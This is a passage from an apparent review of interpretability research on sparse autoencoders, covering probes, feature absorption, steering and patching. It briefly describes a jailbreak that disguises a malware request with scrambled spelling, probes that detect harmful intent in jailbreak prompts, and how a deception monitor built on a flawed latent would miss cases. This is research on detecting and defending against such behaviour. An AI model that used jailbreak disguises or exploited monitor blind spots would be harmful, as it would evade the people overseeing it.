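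To explain individual outputs despite these errors, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong on the prompt they are studying. This correction guarantees that the model matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence for the latents. A better measure is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through latents to the input tokens rather than to these corrections. On one example prompt, it was 61 percent for the cross-layer transcoder and 37 percent for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. In some cases almost none of the influence can be traced to the input. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the activity on the scrambled words was in the corrections, so the latents couldn't explain how the model had recognised the request.

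### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction error might consist of rare features that the dictionary is too small to include, noise that the network ignores, or distortion that the SAE adds. It might also be structure that no sparse sum of directions can represent, and only this would count directly against the strong version of the picture.

Gao and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs fell smoothly as the dictionaries grew, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results much better than one that fell to zero. This suggests that small dictionaries are not the only source of error. Allowing more latents to be active lowered the level at which the error flattened out. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure and, at the extreme, pure noise.

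Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated the remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they looked for the linear map that best predicted the error vector from the original activation vector. The idea is that features missing from the dictionary are still directions in the activation vector, so a linear map should capture much of their contribution. The map predicted roughly half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent depending on the SAE. They call the rest nonlinear error.

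In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, wider dictionaries with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little. We would expect the middle-layer result if wider dictionaries pick up missing features and the nonlinear error contains few of them. Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small.

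The nonlinear error can't be noise that the network ignores. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. If the nonlinear part had been harmless noise in x, restoring it would have made no difference. So the features that current SAEs find don't fit Lewis Smith's description of the feature-based picture, in which whatever the features leave out behaves like noise.

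The remaining explanations are structure that doesn't fit a sparse sum and distortion by the SAE. Engels and colleagues tested one source of distortion by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better set of active latents. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error, though a bad dictionary still could be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with artificial data that an SAE with the wrong sparsity learns mixtures of the true features. Such mixtures might leave a similar error even in a network that fitted the feature-based picture perfectly.

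Another result in the same paper favours the picture. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear function of the activations should roughly predict its squared length. Such a function predicted the squared length of the full activation vectors almost perfectly, but was much less accurate for the nonlinear error. By this test, most of an activation vector looks like a sum of features, but the nonlinear error does not.

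Researchers have also disputed whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size, and called them "pathological". Two later studies instead compared them with steps from one real activation vector towards another, which stay within the kinds of variation the network actually has, and found that the two did similar damage. Random changes make SAE errors look worse by comparison because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions that matter to the network.

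### Detecting concepts

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property of the input. A linear probe learns one direction and measures how far each activation vector extends along it. If SAE latents correspond to the network's own concepts, a probe built from a few of them might need fewer training examples than one that uses all the raw activations, and it might work better on new kinds of text, because it has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

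In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including linear probes and small neural networks.

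Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing a method for each dataset. The researcher picks the method that scores best on a separate validation set, since picking the best SAE probe by its test results would be unfair. They ran this first with only the standard methods and then with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score. With plenty of balanced data, adding them lowered the score slightly, although the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets.

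This was not very surprising, because a helpful bias can add little when data is ample. But SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up only 5 percent of the data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with a linear probe when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. The linear probe did better on average.

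Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.99, which means that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99 percent of the time. When they shifted the data by translating the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so anyone who had labelled it "living rooms" from English examples would have been wrong about what it detects.

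An earlier note from Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But it fell to 8.7 percent once they also gave the standard probes a good way of combining tokens, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

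Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a problem closer to AI safety. They built probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. The test data came from different datasets than the training data and used different jailbreaks. It also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

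A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the shifted data, on the same scale as AUC. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data well. Around 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the raw activations on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on shifted data. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error, so no choice of latents could have recovered it.

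The team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing these results, other groups' failures and known defects of SAEs. It did find SAEs useful for checking datasets. For example, a latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a pattern that a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to detect flaws in datasets, but found that ordinary probes could expose the same flaws.

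Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments test whether a classifier does better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. The former could be false of any network, he argued, and even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise much better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets, having a language model rank latents by relevance. Removing the less relevant latents helped a little on two of the datasets, but far too little to make up for the drop in performance on shifted data.

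A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE has failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter questioned whether the benchmark's concepts were the right ones to look for. The network may have its own notion of harmful intent, which overlaps heavily with the benchmark's but isn't identical. An SAE that found the network's version would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it described the network better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

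These objections defend the feature-based picture well, but they are a weaker defence of SAEs as a tool. The linear probe's success on harmful intent fits the picture fairly well, because a linear probe is a single direction, and this one kept working on jailbreaks and datasets that weren't in its training data. This doesn't prove that the network has a feature for harmful intent, since the probe could be adding up many finer features, as in the example of the "red" neurons. But the result would be much harder to explain if the network stored such information in a way that directions can't capture. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their work as one data point about current SAEs, and acknowledge that even the true features might have helped their probes only slightly.

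### Feature absorption

Some of these failures come from a defect of SAEs whose cause is well understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear probe classified it correctly. Instead, a latent for the word "short" itself was active.

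The "short" latent supplied the "starts with S" information in place of the main latent. Its direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it from the computation strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues first took out the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call it feature absorption when a specific latent absorbs part of a more general one, which then stops responding to the specific case.

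The sparsity penalty causes this. Let "starts with S" and "short" be two perpendicular features of length one, each active at strength 1 on the word "short". An SAE whose latents match these features needs both latents to represent the word, with strengths that add up to 2. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can represent the word alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The first latent has to stay off for "short", so it ends up meaning "starts with S, except for 'short'".

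Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only alongside another, and confirmed it with artificial data. They used four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, the SAE's latent for the second feature failed to fire whenever the first was present. In real language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. None of the SAEs matched a linear probe at identifying first letters, and changing their size or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

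Absorption is hard to notice from the examples people use to label latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a latent that might respond to 95 percent of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5 percent. Someone reading a list of its strongest activations would see only words starting with S. A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap, and a monitor that relied on that latent would miss some cases of deception.

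Matryoshka SAEs have less all-or-nothing absorption. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that they are still prone to a "soft" form, which checking whether a latent is on or off doesn't detect, and suggests that fully solving absorption may require rethinking the sparsity constraint. *HiPACE* (2026) tries to predict when an SAE will save capacity by using one shared direction for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate directions for apples, bananas and pears.

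Absorption is unusual evidence about the feature-based picture because the experiments examine the network separately from the SAE. The SAE had no reliable latent for "starts with S", but the model's answer for "short" still depended on the "starts with S" direction. In this case, the prediction based on the latent failed, but the network behaved much as the feature-based picture predicts.

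## Does an active feature change what the model does?

If a network uses its features, changing a feature's strength should change the output, as happened when Chanin and colleagues removed the latent for "short". Most labels on latents come from reading the texts on which a latent is most active and describing what they have in common. This is weaker evidence, because it shows when the latent is active but not how it affects the output.

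### Information the network doesn't use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network in which a hidden number can track the input perfectly without affecting the output. The network turns an input number x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden number is a copy of the input, so a probe could read the input from it without error. But its weight in the output is zero, so changing it has no effect. Changing a model's activations along any direction perpendicular to everything later layers read also leaves the output unchanged.

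In real networks, neuron activations can vary in many directions without affecting later computation. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. A probe trained on these neurons can still use information from every dimension, including those.

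In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, as in "([{}])". A probe could estimate the nesting depth at the current position, and on harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth directions from the activations didn't lower the networks' accuracy. But blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its opening partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

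When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions the network attends to, they found that depth and distance helped direct attention. The first experiment therefore shows only that the networks could work without the directions the probe had found, not that they ignore depth.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, found that vectors in the middle layers could change the answer even though probes found little about the count in them. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the objects' vectors, but those vectors no longer affected the answer. In language models, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task where a probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9 percent of the trials that the model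 got wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that neuroscientists have the same problem. They can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation vector x and let the later layers run as usual. If f is a direction of length one and a is its strength, ablation either sets a to zero, by replacing x with x − af, or sets it to its average value. A worse output shows that the network relied on whatever the direction carried on those inputs, but the direction's label could still be wrong.

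Steering replaces x with x + αf, where the researcher chooses α. If the output moves towards the expected behaviour, later layers can respond to the direction. But they may not normally do so, especially if α is far larger than any strength that occurs naturally.

Patching copies part of the network's state from one input to another. To patch from input A into input B along f, researchers replace x_B with x_B + (p_A − p_B)f, where p_A and p_B are the dot products of f with the activation vectors x_A and x_B. For example, if f stores whether a subject is singular or plural, the model should now produce a verb that agrees with A's subject rather than B's. This tests the feature's label more directly than ablation does. The new strength, p_A, comes from a real input, but its combination with the rest of x_B may never occur naturally.

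Barez and colleagues recommend using several such tests together, and comparing the damage from an ablation with that from removing random components of the same size. This comparison is needed because removing almost any part of a network may make it perform worse. In the bracket networks, removing a random set of directions did more harm than removing the same number of directions for distance.

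### Latents with the expected effects

Some latents affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Claude began talking about the bridge. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects more systematically by studying how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does…"

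Marks and colleagues treated SAE latents and reconstruction errors as parts of the model's computation. For each part, they estimated how the choice of verb would change if its value came from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject. They kept the parts with the largest effects, called a circuit, and set everything else to its average value. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

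where m is the model's preference between the two verbs. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average.

Fewer than 100 parts of the circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because some of the parts were reconstruction errors, each a whole vector rather than a single number. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, severely disrupted the model. In the reverse test, which was fairer, ablating a few parts of the circuit eliminated the model's ability to choose the verb, even with all the errors left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds.

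Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession only 61.9 percent of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4 percent of the time. A person then looked through the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, while agreement with gender fell to 54 percent, close to chance. Removing neurons instead raised accuracy only to 75.5 percent. This is good evidence that the network used those latents, because human judgements about their meaning correctly predicted what removing them would do.

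### Latents that describe the input

Marks and colleagues chose latents by their estimated effects, but researchers more often choose them by when they are active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that this can select latents that have little effect on the output. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A score based on activations ranked one latent first in importance for this task and another 23rd. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

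Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results were similar. In four models, they used each latent's correlation with the output to predict whether removing the latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. When removal had any effect, these predictions were right 17 to 35 percent of the time. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right 91 to 97 percent of the time. The correlation method did worse than a coin toss partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

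Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that capture patterns in the input (input features) from latents that directly promote certain words in the output (output features). They multiplied each latent's direction by the model's final output weights to list the 20 tokens it would promote most if it acted on the output directly. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the top token from the list.

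Of 6,800 latents scored in two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Latents in between had low scores on both. One early latent responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering with this latent had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Steering with a late latent for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

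The repeated "school" suggests that the network uses the "primary" latent. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is what we would expect from a feature that means "this word is 'primary'". The output score, however, measures whether the model becomes more likely to write "primary" itself. A latent in the middle of the network could also feed into later computations without directly promoting any word. Low output scores therefore show that a label based on the input is a poor guide to steering, but a latent with a low score may still affect what the model does.

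### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported the most influential negative result on steering. It took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE latents at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested how well methods could detect each concept in text and make the model include it in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

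| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by how well it detects labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
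| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing better latents for detection improved the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst steering methods. This gap could mean that directions carry information the model doesn't use, but it can also occur when the feature-based picture is true.

The best direction for reading a feature can be a bad direction for changing it. Suppose a network stores a concept of strength c along (1, 0) and an unrelated property of strength n along (1, 1), so that its activation vector is x = (c + n, n). The best probe for c subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering by adding (1, −1) to x raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) instead would raise c and leave n unchanged.

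Prompting worked best, but this is weak evidence about how models represent concepts, because developers train them to follow prompts. The ReFT-r1 result matters more for the feature-based picture, because ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single direction and did nearly as well as LoRA. The poor scores of SAE latents are better evidence against the latents or their labels than against directions in general.

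Later work supports this reading. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, using only latents with output scores of at least 0.1. Their steering scores at the two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. But their scores without filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387, so most of the improvement at the later layer came from something other than choosing latents by their effects. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's.

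Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents roughly matched the published LoRA score, but did worse than prompting. They also filtered latents by output score, but dropping this filter made little difference. Bad labels may therefore explain much of the original failure. However, they kept only the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, so their results show that some latents steer as labelled, but not that a typical one does.

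Jørgensen and Hansen's success is a little surprising, given how badly correlations predicted effects for Guo and colleagues. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour weren't the best for steering. The difference may lie in the task, since Jørgensen and Hansen only needed the model to mention a topic, whereas Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one particular answer.

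### Steering that works on some inputs

Averages can hide cases where steering does the opposite of what it should. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. For each dataset, they subtracted the average activation vector for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it. They then added multiples of this difference, from −1.5 to 1.5, to the model's activations and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer with the behaviour. If steering works, this preference should rise steadily with the multiple.

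For several datasets, steering the model towards a behaviour made it less likely to show that behaviour on almost half of the inputs. The effect often depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which suggests that the behaviours themselves, or the questions about them, caused much of the difficulty.

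*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later examined 36 such datasets on the Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between pairs of answers pointed in similar directions and the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. The thesis concludes that a straight line is often a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

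This may be right, since some concepts could lie on curves, but the pattern has another explanation that fits the feature-based picture. Tan and colleagues suggest that what people call one behaviour may be several behaviours inside the model. If different questions involve different features, the differences between answers will point in different directions, and their average may suit none of the questions well. Each feature could still be a direction. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to group the questions and test whether a separate direction steers each group reliably.

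### Why a null result can mislead

An ablation may change nothing because the network has another way of doing the same thing. Let two latents have strengths a₁ and a₂, and suppose a later layer computes

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂).

When both latents are active at strength 1, y is 1. Removing either one leaves the other, so y is still 1, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers y to 0. Gradients also miss this effect, because small changes in either strength don't change y while their sum is above 1. Guo and colleagues' method would predict no effect even from removing both.

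A backup can also be inactive until another latent is removed. Suppose that y = a₁ + a₂, where a₂ = ReLU(1 − a₁) and the second latent is in a later layer. Normally a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0. If a researcher removes the first latent by setting a₁ to 0, a₂ rises to 1 and y stays at 1. The second latent wouldn't have appeared in a list of latents active before the removal. The researcher can expose the backup by holding a₂ at 0 while removing the first latent, which lowers y to 0. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and co-workers, who found backups of this kind in large language models.

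Testing every combination is impractical because 300 active latents form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Researchers can instead remove whole families of related latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) did this in a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle. Removing one family of 194 latents changed the error by only about 0.02 degrees, and the removals had no selective effect compared with matched control groups. This is much better evidence than a null result from one latent, but the latents might still matter for outputs other than the direction estimate.

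A steering test can miss a real effect because of how it measures the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steering effect of exactly 0.0 in a small artificial network. Steering did change the activations, but the latent pointed almost opposite to the feature, so the change pushed the output below zero, and a ReLU set it to zero.

### Why a positive result can mislead

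The tiny network from earlier also shows how an intervention can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. Its hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The second number is always 0 on real inputs, so the pathway through it is dormant, and x reaches the output only through the third number. But an intervention that changed only the second number would change the output.

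Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the useless first number with the dormant second one. The hidden vector for 3 is (3, 0, 3), and patching changes it to (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if we had changed the input to 5. The patch appears to succeed even though it did not change the third number, which normally carries the information. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the second number.

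Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The correct next word was "Mary." They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired, to look for a direction that stores the order of the names. Patching all the neurons in one MLP layer increased the model's preference for the correct name by 8 percent, while patching one learned direction among the same neurons reduced it by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that isn't passed to later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent, so most of the effect depended on information that later layers don't normally receive.

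DAS doesn't always produce this illusion. In the residual stream, a learned direction gave 140.7 percent, and still 127.5 percent after the same kind of correction. Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the model stores the order of the names there.

Researchers still dispute whether the MLP result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that even in the tiny network, the labels "dormant" and "used" depend on the choice of axes, and rotating the axes can swap them. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a real model, because such a rotation would have to mix different components. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that a 2024 reply rejected the dormant-pathway explanation, and they offer a more general way to judge such results.

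The test compares the effect of patching one part of a state with the effect of patching all of it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, and in the tiny network they add up exactly. Changing the input from 3 to 5 should raise the output by 2. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 2, the third number in the state contributes another 2, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

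Distributed alignment search (DAS) is usually trained to favor larger effects, so it tends to find directions that have them. In one small model, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of patching the entire state instead of maximizing the effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned directions' effects close to that of the entire state. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the network uses that direction.

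SAE latents are less exposed to this bias because SAE training usually doesn't reward effects on the output. But choosing the latents with the largest effects reintroduces some of it, and very strong steering can activate pathways that normally do nothing. Arad and colleagues, for example, compute their output score by adding a latent at ten times the activation of the most active latent. A latent with a high score can change the model's output at that strength, but may not do so at normal strengths.

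### Testing whether an effect is specific

Interventions can also be too broad. If removing a supposed "negation" latent makes a model misread sentences with "not", the removal may have damaged the model's ability to process negation, the word "not" or text in general. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to a component just because a probe can decode that meaning from it and the model needs the component. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats a requirement from earlier work that an intervention should change the target property completely and leave unrelated information unchanged.

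*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented in 2026, turns these requirements into "mechanistic unit tests", named after the small automatic checks programmers run on code. Suppose researchers claim a latent makes a customer-service model recognise requests for refunds. Its effect should persist when a request is harmlessly reworded, such as "I'd like my money back". It should disappear on matched negatives, which look similar but lack the property, such as "I don't want a refund". The intervention should do little damage to the model's other abilities and work better than simple alternatives that make equally large changes.

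The proposal is to plot the effect on the target behaviour against off-target damage at several intervention strengths, so that a method can't look better just by intervening more strongly. If two methods change refund requests equally but one also ruins the model's grammar, the plot will show it. For SAEs, random dictionaries are one baseline that takes little compute. So far, the evidence for the tests is a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, in which measuring only the target effect missed failures involving particular words and negation. The tests can reject a claim about a feature, but they don't help find the right one.

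### Which null results would refute the claim?

If changing one latent doesn't affect a behaviour, and researchers have ruled out backups that compensate for the change, this shows at most that the latent isn't a feature the network uses for that behaviour. To challenge the claim that networks compute with features, researchers would need to find a layer that clearly matters to a behaviour and show that the layer's features don't affect it.

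Patching can test whether active features change the model's answer. In a standard transformer, all of the input's influence on the answer passes through the activation vectors at each layer. If inputs A and B have the same length, copying all the vectors in one layer from A to B therefore gives B the answer for A. Each vector is the sum of an SAE's reconstruction and its reconstruction error, so researchers can copy the two parts separately. The feature-based picture would be damaged if copying every latent's strength left B's answer unchanged, while copying only the errors changed it fully to A's.

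Researchers would have to run the test in both directions to rule out a backup. If the latents and the errors could each produce a behaviour alone, copying in latents from an input without the behaviour wouldn't remove it, but copying latents from an input with the behaviour into one without it would introduce it. No effect in either direction would mean the network wasn't using the latents for this behaviour.

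Even then, the errors might contain features that the dictionary lacked. The result would count against the strong version of the picture only if it held for larger dictionaries and for directions found in other ways, and only if the methods used had succeeded on known features in the same network. The behaviour would then depend on the activations in a way that no small set of directions could capture. None of the experiments above found this pattern. In Pythia-70M, the reconstruction errors mattered a great deal, but removing a few latents destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb even with the errors left intact.

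## Do the features describe the model, or only sort its data?

The latents for verb choice in Pythia-70M passed a causal test, but researchers know most latents only from the texts that activate them. Text already contains groups before a network processes it. The word "Tuesday" recurs, contracts share stock phrases, and French differs from computer code. Any network that gives different inputs different activation vectors will preserve some of this grouping, even if it has learned nothing. An SAE could then find easily named groups that come from the text, and researchers could mistake them for concepts the network had learned.

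To check for this, researchers can randomise the network, randomise the dictionary, or train the dictionary again and see which latents come back.

### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and randomised the rest. In a third group, they used the weights the models had before training.

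Finally, they fed noise into the trained model. Each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so two occurrences of "Tuesday" had nothing in common. A valid score should fall to chance here.

The latents were scored by automated interpretability. A language model read texts that activated a latent and described what the texts had in common. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. If the description was accurate, these judgements would be right much more often than random guesses.

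In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the score for noise was near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained networks, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

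The result for noise helps to explain the others. As in the BERT example, each word keeps its own vector even in a random network, so an SAE can learn a latent for the token "Tuesday". A description of this latent will be easy to write and completely accurate, but it won't tell us anything about what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread using the entropy −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on a given token. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was usually lower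 and didn't show this rise. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because a latent that is active on a meaningless jumble of words also has high entropy, and the latents for noise had consistently high entropy.

A random network can inherit sparse structure from its input. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so the result is just as sparse. Nonlinear layers may also add sparse structure of their own. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of random MLPs were fairly easy to describe sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They left open whether inherited or added structure matters more in random transformers.

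The feature-based picture's formula for x can therefore hold in a network that has learned nothing. A good sparse description is evidence about what the activation vectors look like, but much weaker evidence that training gave the network those features or that the network computes with them. Heap and colleagues point out that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, since passing on the structure of the input is a basic kind of computation. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

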